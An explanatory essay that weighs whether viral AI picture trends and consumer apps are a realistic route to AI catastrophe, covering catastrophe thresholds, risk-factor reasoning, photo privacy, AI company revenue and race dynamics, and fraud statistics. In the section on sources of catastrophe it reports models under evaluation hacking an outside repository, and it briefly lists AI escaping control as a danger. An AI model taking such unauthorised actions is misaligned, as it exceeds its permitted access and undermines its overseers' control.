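# Are Consumer Apps and Viral Trends a Realistic Route to AI Catastrophe?

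## What counts as a catastrophe and how to test a claimed link

Most people encounter artificial intelligence through apps, platforms, chatbots and personal assistants that anyone can use without training. Some uses become viral trends, which very many people copy within days or weeks because they see others post them. Police forces and security firms regularly warn about such trends, usually because of the risk of fraud or data theft. Researchers, campaigners and some AI companies warn that AI could cause a catastrophe or even end humanity. Some people connect these warnings and treat the apps and trends as steps towards catastrophe.

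Someone uploads a selfie to a chatbot, posts the cartoon it returns and scrolls on to the news. In November 2026, that news included Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026), which described deep fears that the technology could escape human control. The chatbot's maker may be one of the companies such campaigners want to stop. Whether the selfie has anything to do with the lawsuit depends on what causes what, and on how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. It isn't enough that the same industry makes both products, but the link shouldn't be dismissed just because it sounds absurd.

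### How bad is a catastrophe?

A catastrophe is an event or process that causes mass death or comparable damage to a society. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in similar terms in a 2002 paper. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers, the philosopher Toby Ord counts three outcomes as existential: extinction, a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. He excludes anything smaller, including new dark ages, "terrible though they would be".

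The bar for a catastrophe is very high. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#72*, Ord says the Black Death killed between 5 and 14 per cent of the people then alive. Even that doesn't qualify, because humanity recovered.

California drew a much lower line in 2025, when it passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. The act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. (Legally, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.) A "catastrophic risk" under the act is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must come from a single incident, and in that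 incident the model must have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The number 50 is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill had 100, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses this attack to introduce the dangers of malicious use. If a frontier model had given the cult expert help, the attack would have passed California's casualty threshold more than a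 hundred times over, but it would still have fallen far below Ord's.

For everyday technology, the single-incident condition probably matters more than the numerical thresholds, because harm from apps tends to be spread in small amounts across many people and many months. If swindlers used chatbots to take $1,000 from each of two million people, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold. On a plain reading, SB 53 still would not cover it, because the loss would come from two million separate incidents directed by humans.

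### Where a catastrophe could come from

Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the sources of catastrophic AI risk into four groups. People could use AI maliciously, for instance to make a pathogen. Companies or armies could deploy unsafe systems, or hand over control to them, for fear of falling behind rivals. An AI developer could have an accident like the one that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle, or lose a dangerous model to thieves. And AI systems could slip out of human control.

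In 2023 the same writers conceded that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they discussed. That has partly changed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes unauthorised access to outside databases as one of several once-hypothetical dangers that have now been documented.

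Even so, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the hack fell outside the act's disclosure rules, and that OpenAI afterwards asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under the act, losing control of a model is a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. The hack was a real case of the fourth danger on the list, but it fell well below even California's modest threshold.

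Picture apps are not on that list. If a selfie trend contributes to a catastrophe, it does so indirectly, by making one of the listed dangers worse or by weakening a society's ability to cope.

### Risk factors, and slow catastrophes

Ord calls this sort of indirect influence a risk factor, meaning something that is not itself a catastrophe but makes one more likely or harder to respond to. His standard example is war between great powers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he guesses that removing any chance of such a war over the coming century would reduce total existential risk by about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, great-power war accounts for about one in 60, or somewhat more than one percentage point. For climate change, he guesses between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

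These are one philosopher's guesses, and he calls the climate figure very rough. The method is more useful than the figures because it works for any factor. It compares the total risk with and without the factor, and the difference is that factor's marginal contribution. Contributions overlap, so adding them up would not give the total risk. For example, ending great-power war might also remove some of the risk from climate tensions.

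Ord also thinks the concept of a risk factor is dangerous, because almost everything affects the largest risks a little (better schooling probably lowers them), so people can relabel whatever cause they already cared about as work on human survival. Calling an app a "risk factor" is therefore almost uninformative without an estimate of how much it raises the risk.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) applied Ord's concept of an existential risk factor to AI that already existed, including the systems that recommend posts on social media. In one chain they propose, recommendations increase political polarisation, polarisation leads to legislators who will not compromise, and this slows action on urgent threats. Their diagram of such chains ends at nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and uncontrolled AI. They said they were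 not trying to work out the net effect, benefits included. The diagram is a good guide to where to look for a link, but it doesn't show how strong each link is.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk by how the catastrophe arrives. A decisive catastrophe comes through one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one comes through many smaller disruptions that build on one another and weaken society until a trigger that a healthier society would have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse. Ord's book takes the decisive view, describing a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" (quoted in Kasirzadeh, 2024). California's single-incident rule has the same effect in law.

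The more natural argument for worrying about everyday technology is that small harms could add up to a catastrophe, since hardly anyone believes that a photo filter will suddenly kill millions of people. Researchers disagree about whether small harms accumulate in this way, but a fair test has to allow for that possibility.

Kasirzadeh also points out that "risk" has at least four meanings: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the damage. This ambiguity causes a good deal of confusion. A police officer who calls a trend "a risk" normally means that it can harm somebody, but a reader who has just finished an article about extinction may take this as a statement about probability.

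### Five questions

Anyone who wants to know whether a particular app or trend is a route to catastrophe can ask:

1. What chain of causes does the claim describe?
2. Which steps of the chain has anyone observed?
3. How large is the effect?
4. What would have happened without the app or trend?
5. What must still be added to reach catastrophe?

Writing out the chain often shows where a claim is weak. "Selfie trends feed dangerous AI" might mean that the trend brings a company users, the users bring in money, the money pays for stronger models, and a stronger model escapes control. Each link needs its own evidence, and the probabilities multiply. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says of double catastrophes that two independent events with a chance of one in 100 each have a chance of one in 10,000 together. A chain is more probable if its steps are correlated, so that the first makes the second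 much more likely, but that correlation also needs evidence. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, wondered whether people find such stories convincing because each added detail makes them more vivid, even though it also makes them less probable. Ord thought that could well be right, but warned that it is always easy to accuse the other side of a bias.

The second question guards against treating evidence about one kind of risk as evidence about another. If a company has collected images of ten million faces, thieves may want them, but the collection is not evidence that a model will escape.

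The opposite mistake is to treat a step as impossible because nobody has seen it happen. If something terrible would be easy to do and hardly anyone does it, that clean record suggests that few people want to. But as Ord says, the record covers only the people who had the means. It would be much less reassuring if a hundred times as many people had them.

How much an app or trend adds to the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on which danger it affects. A risk factor works by increasing some other danger, so a slight increase in a large danger can add more risk than doubling a small one. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at about one in 10,000 per century, and from AI with the wrong goals, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report, at one in ten. Doubling the pandemic figure would add one in 10,000 to the total. Raising the AI figure by just 1%, from 10% to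 10.1%, would add one in 1,000, ten times as much. The best reason not to dismiss everyday technology out of hand is that, if Ord is anywhere near right about AI, even a weak effect on how companies build it could matter.

In the fourth question, "without" can mean without one app or without every app of its kind. If one cartoon app vanished, its users could move to a rival, so its marginal effect would be close to nil. Removing every such app might make a real difference. A claim about "selfie trends" therefore needs a different comparison from a claim about one company's product, and people often confuse the two. The comparison can also show that an app reduces risk, since some uses of AI make a society better at handling threats. SB 53 contains a narrow version of this question. It does not count risk from information that a model gives out if the same information is publicly accessible,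 in substantially similar form, from a source other than a general-purpose AI model of this type.

The other conditions needed for a catastrophe depend on the route. A decisive route might require a working weapon and a person willing to use it, or a model that no one can shut down. An accumulative route would require much more damage of the same sort, then a trigger, and then a failure to recover. A claim that depends on many other conditions can still be true, but most of the explanation for the catastrophe, if one came, would lie outside the app.

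### A calculation with invented numbers

Every figure about the trend in this example is invented. Suppose the probability of some catastrophe is 1.00 per cent if a trend never happens and 1.01 per cent if it does. The trend's marginal contribution is the difference, 0.01 percentage points:

0.0101 − 0.0100 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Suppose also that 100 million people take part and that each contributes equally. Then each person's share is:

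0.0001 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.000000000001, or 1 in a trillion

The first figure is probably too high. It is a tenth of the lowest figure Ord guessed for climate change over a century, and a picture trend is over in weeks. It is also easy to misreport. Going from 1.00 to 1.01 per cent is a relative increase of 1 per cent, so a journalist could truthfully write that the trend "raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 per cent". Many readers would take that to mean a rise from 1 per cent to 2, which is a hundred times the actual increase.

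For someone deciding whether to turn a selfie into a cartoon, a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe is negligible as a risk to their own safety. They would do better to think about where the photo goes and who could misuse it. The chance matters slightly more if they also count the lives of strangers. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, joining in causes an expected one-millionth of a death. If it would kill all eight billion people alive, the figure is 0.008 deaths, and it is no longer obvious that the cartoon is worth the risk.

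But that result depends entirely on an invented number. If the trend raised the probability to 1.0001 per cent instead of 1.01, the share would be a hundred times smaller, and no existing instrument could detect the difference. When the size of an effect is this uncertain, the observed steps in the chain are better evidence than the final calculated figure.

A government faces a different decision because it can act on all 100 million uploads at once. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 100 lives, which would justify some effort if the estimate had real evidence behind it. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total is large. Likewise, one upload may add almost no risk even if all of them together add enough to matter. So it may be reasonable for a person to post the cartoon and for a regulator to ask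 what the company is doing with the photos, the users and the money. If a rule for one company would prevent the harm, the regulator need not ask 100 million people to stop.

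## Viral picture trends: the photos, the data and the money

In February 2026, it was popular to ask ChatGPT for a caricature of oneself and one's job "based on everything you know about me", and to post the result. Eastern Eye's *ChatGPT caricature trend could expose users to identity theft, experts warn* reported that people who had never told ChatGPT much about themselves had to supply the details first, and that many uploaded a photo.

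In September, 1980s-style portraits were in fashion. Pavithran's *Viral AI 80s photo trend* describes people on Instagram and X giving a clear selfie to ChatGPT or a similar tool and getting back the same face with big hair, neon lighting and film grain. Bollywood actors and politicians joined in. Kylie Minogue posted a real photo from a 1980s film set instead.

In earlier trends, people supplied different things. For the "10-year challenge" in January 2019, they posted an old photo of themselves beside a new one. The technology writer Kate O'Neill publicly asked whether millions of such pairs could be used to train face recognition software to handle ageing, and Facebook replied that it had not started the trend. That July, FaceApp, a Russian-made app, went viral for showing users how they might look when old. The US senator Chuck Schumer asked the FBI to investigate, while the company said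 that it deleted most photos within 48 hours. Lensa, which was popular in late 2022, charged a few dollars to turn ten or more selfies into a set of fantasy portraits.

### Who gave the warnings

Delhi Police responded to the 1980s portraits with a post on X: "Looks like nostalgia but it could be a trap". The force said that criminals could use people's photos for fake profiles, blackmail or fraud, but its advice was narrower. According to Kanchwala's *1980s AI Photos*, the police told people to keep their photos away from AI tools of unknown origin and not to click on unfamiliar links offering the filter. A person using ChatGPT's own app was doing neither, though some headlines named ChatGPT.

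Kanchwala's article closes with a paragraph on the rise in cyberattacks, the hacks that AI companies have disclosed, and the calls from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to pace the development of frontier models. The article moves from a retro hairstyle to the control of frontier AI in a few lines, without explaining how one might lead to the other.

Security companies supplied most of the warnings about the caricatures. Eastern Eye quotes people from four firms, including Matt Conlon of Cytidel, who thought giving the chatbot personal details "could increase the risk of identity theft in the future". Chris Linnell of the consultancy Bridewell was more worried that people get used to handing over photos and details of their work without asking where they go.

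Bob Long of Daon gave the most detailed account of how the harm might happen. In SecurityBrief Asia's *ChatGPT caricature trend raises fresh ID fraud fears* (2026), he points out that a fraudster who knows more about someone can write them a more convincing message, and may be able to answer the questions a bank asks before resetting a password. A caricature full of clues about someone's job and hobbies helps with both. It also shows which people have a lot of personal information available. Long recommends that businesses stop using passwords and personal questions, and Daon sells the technology that would replace them, including biometric checks.

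His mechanism is plausible despite that commercial interest. It concerns the picture that people post, so it would apply even if OpenAI deleted everything within the hour. But he doesn't estimate how much a caricature adds to what a fraudster could learn from the same person's LinkedIn page, and as a seller of identity checks he has little reason to find out whether it adds only a little.

### What happens to an uploaded photo

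An uploaded photo goes to the provider's servers. Pavithran reports that OpenAI may use conversations from ordinary consumer accounts, including the images in them, to improve its models unless the user opts out, though this does not mean that every photo ends up in training. Users opt out by switching off the setting "Improve the model for everyone". This covers new conversations, so it is worth doing before uploading a photo. Users can also open a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI says it does not train on and deletes within 30 days, with certain exceptions.

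The general exceptions to deletion can be large. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the requirement lasted until September. A court order like this can stop a company from deleting data as it promised, even when there has been no theft or deceit.

Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI's privacy policy also allows broad sharing of content with affiliates and service providers. Pavithran notes that photos can show house numbers and vehicle plates in the background, and that hidden data in the file can include the date, the device and sometimes the location. Cropping the picture removes some of this information.

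Mohamed Mohsen Ramadan, who heads an AI and cybersecurity unit at the Arab Center for Research and Studies, says in Al Arabiya's *AI expert warns against latest trend using ChatGPT* that a photo used in training could remain embedded in a model after the user has deleted their account. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model and normally leaves no copy of any single picture, but in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the image generator Stable Diffusion to reproduce some of its training images almost exactly. They concentrated on the 350,000 images that occurred most often in its training data and recovered about a hundred. A selfie uploaded once is unlikely to be memorised this way, though nobody can rule it out.

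The discussion so far assumes a provider with a published policy, a reputation and an address where a court can send an order. A copycat app may have none of these. Its makers can wait for a trend, put up a page promising the same filter and ask for a selfie, then perhaps a phone number, a password or a card payment. During the FaceApp craze, the security company Kaspersky found a fake version of the app that installed adware, and counted about 500 people who had encountered it within two days. Adware is much less serious than identity theft, but this harm has a clear causal link to a picture trend. It reached people through an impostor, so Delhi Police were right to focus their warning on copycats.

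### Looking for a victim

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports of harm from AI. The monitor separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where harm is plausible. An AI system writes the summaries and assigns the labels, and the OECD asks readers not to treat them as its official view.

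Two of its entries concern picture apps. The OECD's *AI Photo Editing Apps Raise Digital Identity Theft Risks, Experts Warn*, from December 2022, covers a cybersecurity expert's warning that criminals could turn photos uploaded to Lensa and similar apps into deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) or fake accounts. The OECD's *Cyber Police Alert* covers a May 2025 warning from Mexico City's cyber police about apps that turn photos into cartoons. Both entries carry the label "hazard", and neither reports an incident. The Mexican entry collects ten news articles from two days, all based on the same police warning, so someone who saw several of them could easily have believed that evidence was growing.

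Two entries can't prove that no selfie trend has led to identity theft. The monitor relies on press reports, and such a theft would be very hard to trace. A woman who finds a loan in her name can't tell whether the thief started from her caricature, her Facebook page or a leaked hotel database, and the theft may come years after the trend. Still, if the trends had caused theft on a large scale, one would expect a few traced cases among all those warnings. The evidence is consistent with the trends adding anywhere from nothing to a modest amount to a type of fraud that is common without them.

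Lensa did cause some visible harm, of a kind that warnings about hypothetical identity theft hadn't covered. When the journalist Melissa Heikkilä tried the app in 2022, 16 of her 100 portraits were topless, though she hadn't asked for that.

### The photos that were public already

How much a trend adds depends on what people can already do with photos online. The American company Clearview AI copied pictures of faces from websites and social networks without asking anyone. Its software converts each face into a string of numbers that works rather like a fingerprint. When a police officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, the software searches for similar strings and returns the matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview had more than 3 billion images when *The New York Times* revealed this in January 2020. It had more than 30 billion by September 2024, when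 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million.

This misuse has had identifiable victims. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. *The New York Times* later reported that a Louisiana sheriff's office had relied on a false match from Clearview.

Clearview built its collection from the holiday snaps and profile pictures that people had been posting for fifteen years, without needing a viral trend. If 130 million people had each responded to a picture trend by posting one new, clear photo of their face, and Clearview had collected every one, its 30 billion images would have grown by about 0.4 per cent. A cartoon is also a poor source for face recognition, although a 1980s-style portrait, which keeps the person's features, would be better.

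How much people give up by joining in depends on how many photos of them are already public. One more makes no practical difference to someone with hundreds, but a person who has kept their face off the internet gives up much more, as does a child whose parent uploads the picture. Uploading a selfie to a chatbot gives one company a copy, while posting the result lets anyone collect one.

A picture trend could conceivably lead to catastrophe by helping a tyranny stay in power. Ord counts a dystopia with no way out as an existential catastrophe, and a government that could recognise every face in every street would be harder to overthrow. Police forces do use face recognition, and some governments use it against dissidents. But a state already has its citizens' passport and identity card photos, which are sharp, front-facing and attached to a legal name, so it would gain next to nothing from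 their caricatures. This is a decent argument for limiting face recognition rather than for worrying about the trend.

### Could selfies train a more dangerous model?

A selfie could make a model more dangerous only if OpenAI kept the photo and trained the model on it, and that training made the model better at helping to build a weapon, breaking into computers or escaping control.

The idea fails at the last step. A model learns to break into computers from code, documentation and a lot of practice on programming tasks, and it learns about pathogens from scientific writing. Selfies contain nothing about either. They can improve a model's ability to draw and recognise people, which matters for deepfakes and surveillance, both serious subjects. General skill with images also helps an AI agent that must read a screen, but such an agent hardly needs more pictures of faces.

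Photos of faces are also plentiful. In 2022 the non-profit LAION published an index of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, which anyone could use to train an image generator. Researchers also already had the kind of data that the 10-year challenge was suspected of gathering. Since 2014 they had had a public collection of more than 160,000 photos of 2,000 celebrities at different ages, labelled by year. O'Neill was right that a large, tidy set of pairs would be convenient, and the challenge may have saved some company work, but that is less significant than giving it a new capability.

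The caricature trend would be an especially odd way to collect data, because users ask ChatGPT to work from information it already has. For a regular user, OpenAI held nearly all of that information before the trend began, and the only addition was a photo. The model generates the pictures itself, so they contain little about the world that it had not already learned.

When a picture trend goes viral, OpenAI learns which pictures people ask for and which they like. Users' approval is much more useful for training than their faces, but training on it can make a model worse, as later happened with GPT-4o. That danger would exist even if nobody ever uploaded a photo.

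### A million users in an hour

Money is a more plausible link between viral trends and AI catastrophe, because almost anything popular can bring in revenue. The test case is the March 2025 craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away*.

On 25 March OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, and within days users were turning wedding photos, pet pictures and favourite memes into images in the style of Studio Ghibli films. On 27 March Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company's chips were "melting" and announced temporary limits on the number of images. Four days later he wrote that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. It had taken five days to reach its first million after its launch in 2022. By 3 April, according to Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, more than 130 million people had made over 700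 million images, or about five each.

A picture trend can bring an AI company an enormous number of users, but not every trend does. The caricature prompt worked best for people who had been confiding in ChatGPT for months, so it was a weak way to recruit new users. There were also fewer people left to recruit, since ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors.

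Turning users into money is harder. In 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put ChatGPT's weekly audience at more than 900 million and said that around 95 per cent of them paid nothing, a figure relayed in Developments Today's *OpenAI is making its revenue priorities more explicit*. Apply that proportion to the Ghibli craze and assume, very generously, that every paying user among the 130 million had subscribed because of it:

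130,000,000 × 5% × $20 = $130 million a month

If all of them stayed for a year, OpenAI would have taken in about $1.6 billion. On 31 March, during the craze, the company announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The two had been negotiating since at least January, before people began making Ghibli pictures with ChatGPT. Even the inflated revenue estimate is only 4 per cent of $40 billion, and it doesn't subtract the cost of generating 700 million pictures.

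The best-documented AI picture craze probably also slowed work on stronger models for a few weeks, because an advanced chip can't serve users and train new models at the same time. On 1 April Altman warned that a shortage of capacity would delay OpenAI's new releases, and he later said that the company had borrowed computing power from its researchers to keep up with demand.

Over a longer period the effect may well run the other way. A company that has publicly run out of chips has a strong argument for buying more, and it can use the new ones to train models once the fashion passes. It is hard to say how much this mattered. OpenAI had announced Stargate, its plan for data centres worth up to $500 billion, in January 2025, two months before the craze, so the pictures helped to justify a decision it had already made.

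### How one company's hit hurries the others

A popular product can speed up AI development through the revenue it brings in. It can also do so by frightening competitors, and ChatGPT is the clearest example.

OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". That December, *The New York Times* reported that managers at Google had declared a "code red". In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

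Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers who wanted to put safety first, trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Another company's hit product changed Anthropic's decision about when to release. In March 2023 Anthropic explained that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between the model and what was publicly available had narrowed.

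The rush of releases after ChatGPT is evidence for a danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which companies deploy systems too early for fear of falling behind. It shows that rivals released products sooner, but it is less clear how much sooner they trained stronger models. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so neither ChatGPT's revenue nor the excitement about it can have funded that training. Google had been building chatbots for years and had held them back from release. Without ChatGPT, some other chatbot would probably have set off the same rush, though perhaps a year or two later, and people who worry about AI would have welcomed the delay.

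ChatGPT was much more than a picture app, since it could write an essay or fix a program. The picture trend that came closest to having a similar effect began in 2025, when Google released an image generator nicknamed Nano Banana and people used it to turn themselves into plastic figurines. Monthly users of Google's Gemini app rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. In December, Altman declared a code red of his own and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, including its images. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, about ten days later.

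The figurines' role is easy to overstate. Google had also released Gemini 3 in November, a model that beat OpenAI's on many tests, and that alone could have caused the alarm. A company also can't train a frontier model in ten days. But the figurines were part of what made Google look like a threat to OpenAI, and OpenAI responded partly by changing what its staff worked on. This episode is stronger evidence than subscription fees that selfie trends speed up the race.

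### Would the money have come anyway?

Investors and business customers might have paid for frontier models even if consumers had never taken to these products. The accounts for 2026 allow a partial test of this.

In October 2024, OpenAI's CFO, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg that consumers brought in roughly 75 per cent of the company's business, as Gulf News reported. By the start of 2026 their share had fallen to 60 per cent. In August she told shareholders that revenue from businesses had overtaken revenue from consumers, months ahead of the company's forecast, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The Ghibli craze therefore arrived when consumers still brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, while the caricatures and the 1980s portraits arrived as businesses were overtaking them.

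OpenAI's revenue from consumers and businesses together still doesn't cover its costs. Its third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion for the first time, almost three times that of a year earlier, and it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, notes that the company remained far from profitable. Its operating loss for the quarter was about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). These figures imply operating costs of around $21 billion. If consumers supplied at most half the revenue, they covered at most 24% of those costs.

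Anthropic is the more telling case because its models are among the strongest in the world, yet it hardly took part in viral picture trends. It has declined to build an image generator, and there has never been a craze for Claude selfies. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that only 5.4 per cent of American internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30 per cent for ChatGPT. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's business comes from companies.

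Anthropic's accounts became public when it prepared to list its shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with none of it from advertising. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra, customers who pay by usage brought in 79 per cent of revenue and subscribers 21 per cent. Some subscribers are businesses, so the consumer share must be lower. About 11,900 large customers supplied 74 per cent of a full year's revenue, and some 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest.

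OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue totals aren't directly comparable, because the companies count some cloud sales differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that if a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record all $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. Anthropic therefore looks somewhat larger, and more dependent on business customers, than it would under OpenAI's method. Under either method, Anthropic doesn't depend on viral pictures for its revenue, because it has no image generator.

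So a company can reach the frontier without picture trends and with few consumers. This doesn't quite show that the whole industry could have done so, because Anthropic grew while ChatGPT was drawing investors to AI. Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million, and in May 2026 it announced one of $65 billion. In between, ChatGPT showed investors that people wanted this technology, and some of the money they then put in went to companies that consumers barely use. Nobody knows how much of it would have come anyway. Programmers' demand for AI that writes code would surely have attracted a good deal of it, since that is what many of the largest customers pay for.

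Free users are worth something to investors too. Sacra reports that OpenAI has begun testing advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, so people who pay nothing may bring in revenue later. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion on annualised revenue of $50 billion, investors value each dollar of yearly revenue at about $25, so a trend that left behind a lasting increase in revenue could help OpenAI raise many times that amount. But most picture trends are over in weeks, and a shrewd investor would not pay the same multiple for temporary revenue.

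A rough estimate of the direct effect is still possible. Suppose picture trends brought in 5 per cent of what consumers paid OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, an invented share that is probably too high. That would be $250 million, or about 1.2 per cent of the quarter's operating costs. If a company's spending doubles every year, an extra 1.2 per cent lets it reach any given level of spending about six days sooner. On these assumptions, a year of picture trends would leave people working on AI safety about six days less for their work. The effect disappears if investors would have supplied the money anyway, and grows if they treat the trend as a reason to invest more.

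## Fraud and identity theft with AI: how large the ordinary harm is

The police forces and security firms that warned about picture trends were mostly worried about fraud, though they offered little evidence that the trends had caused any. Fraud in general has an enormous number of victims, and some fraudsters now use AI.

The most detailed figures are American. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where people report online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. Investment fraud caused the largest losses, followed by business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or a supplier to get a company to send them money.

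### The first count of AI

The FBI first counted AI-related losses separately in its 2025 report, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted, so nobody can yet say how fast these losses are growing. The shares in this table come from dividing the FBI's AI figures by its totals.

| | All complaints | AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
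| Total losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.648 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.047 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Identity theft | $186 million | $1.6 million | 0.9% |

The last four AI shares may be a little low, because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime leaves about 8,900 AI-related complaints and $95 million unassigned.

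The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from investment fraud, which involves unusually large losses and makes up 19 per cent of AI-related complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints. Without it, the average loss is roughly $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,000 for complaints overall.

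The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, which leaves out victims who never noticed that AI was used. A good voice clone sounds like a real person, and a message from a chatbot looks like any other message. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved.

The label can also cover cases where AI did very little. Somebody who loses money to an "AI trading robot" will probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the robot never existed. This bait is common enough that *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission's testimony to Congress, describes cases against companies that made false claims about earning money with AI. FBI analysts work out the type of crime from what victims write, because victims aren't given a box to tick for it. Bagdoyan (2026) explained this in *Consumer Protection*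 on behalf of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Criminals may have used AI in fraud worth far more than $893 million, but AI may have caused much less than $893 million of the losses. If a victim would have believed a script written by a human, using a chatbot to write it saved the fraudster some time but didn't increase the loss. No agency measures how much AI adds to the losses.

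Financial losses are also a poor measure of some of the worst harm. Extortion was the second most common type of AI-related complaint, with 1,764 cases, but reported losses were only $2.9 million. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion (threats to publish sexual images of the victim) in 2025, including cases that didn't involve AI. It had earlier linked at least 20 suicides to the sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023.

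### Scams that start on social media

In 2025, people told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, that they had lost about $2.1 billion to scams that began on social media. That was about eight times the 2020 figure, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026). Scams that began on Facebook caused the largest losses, with WhatsApp and Instagram far behind. Shopping scams were the most common type, and buyers usually never received the goods. Investment scams took $1.1 billion, more than half of the total, and romance scams took $298 million.

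Social media makes it easier for fraudsters to find and persuade victims, even if they don't use AI themselves. They can adapt their story to a person's profile, and they can buy advertisements aimed at people of a certain age or with certain interests, as legitimate businesses do.

The timing also limits how much of the growth AI can explain. Losses rose from $261 million in 2020 to $1.2 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. About half of the increase up to 2025 therefore came before ordinary people had a capable chatbot. AI may well have contributed to the other half, but the earlier growth shows that these scams could spread quickly without it.

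### Why the totals don't add up

The FTC counted $15.9 billion in losses from all kinds of fraud in 2025. Adding this to the FBI's $20.9 billion would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre. If a man reports to the FBI that he lost $10,000 to a romance scam on Facebook, the same $10,000 can appear in the FBI's total, the FTC's total and the FTC's figure for social media.

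The agencies also count different things. The FBI includes ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computer and demand payment, while the FTC includes frauds sent by mail. Bagdoyan told Congress that the government had no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of the losses.

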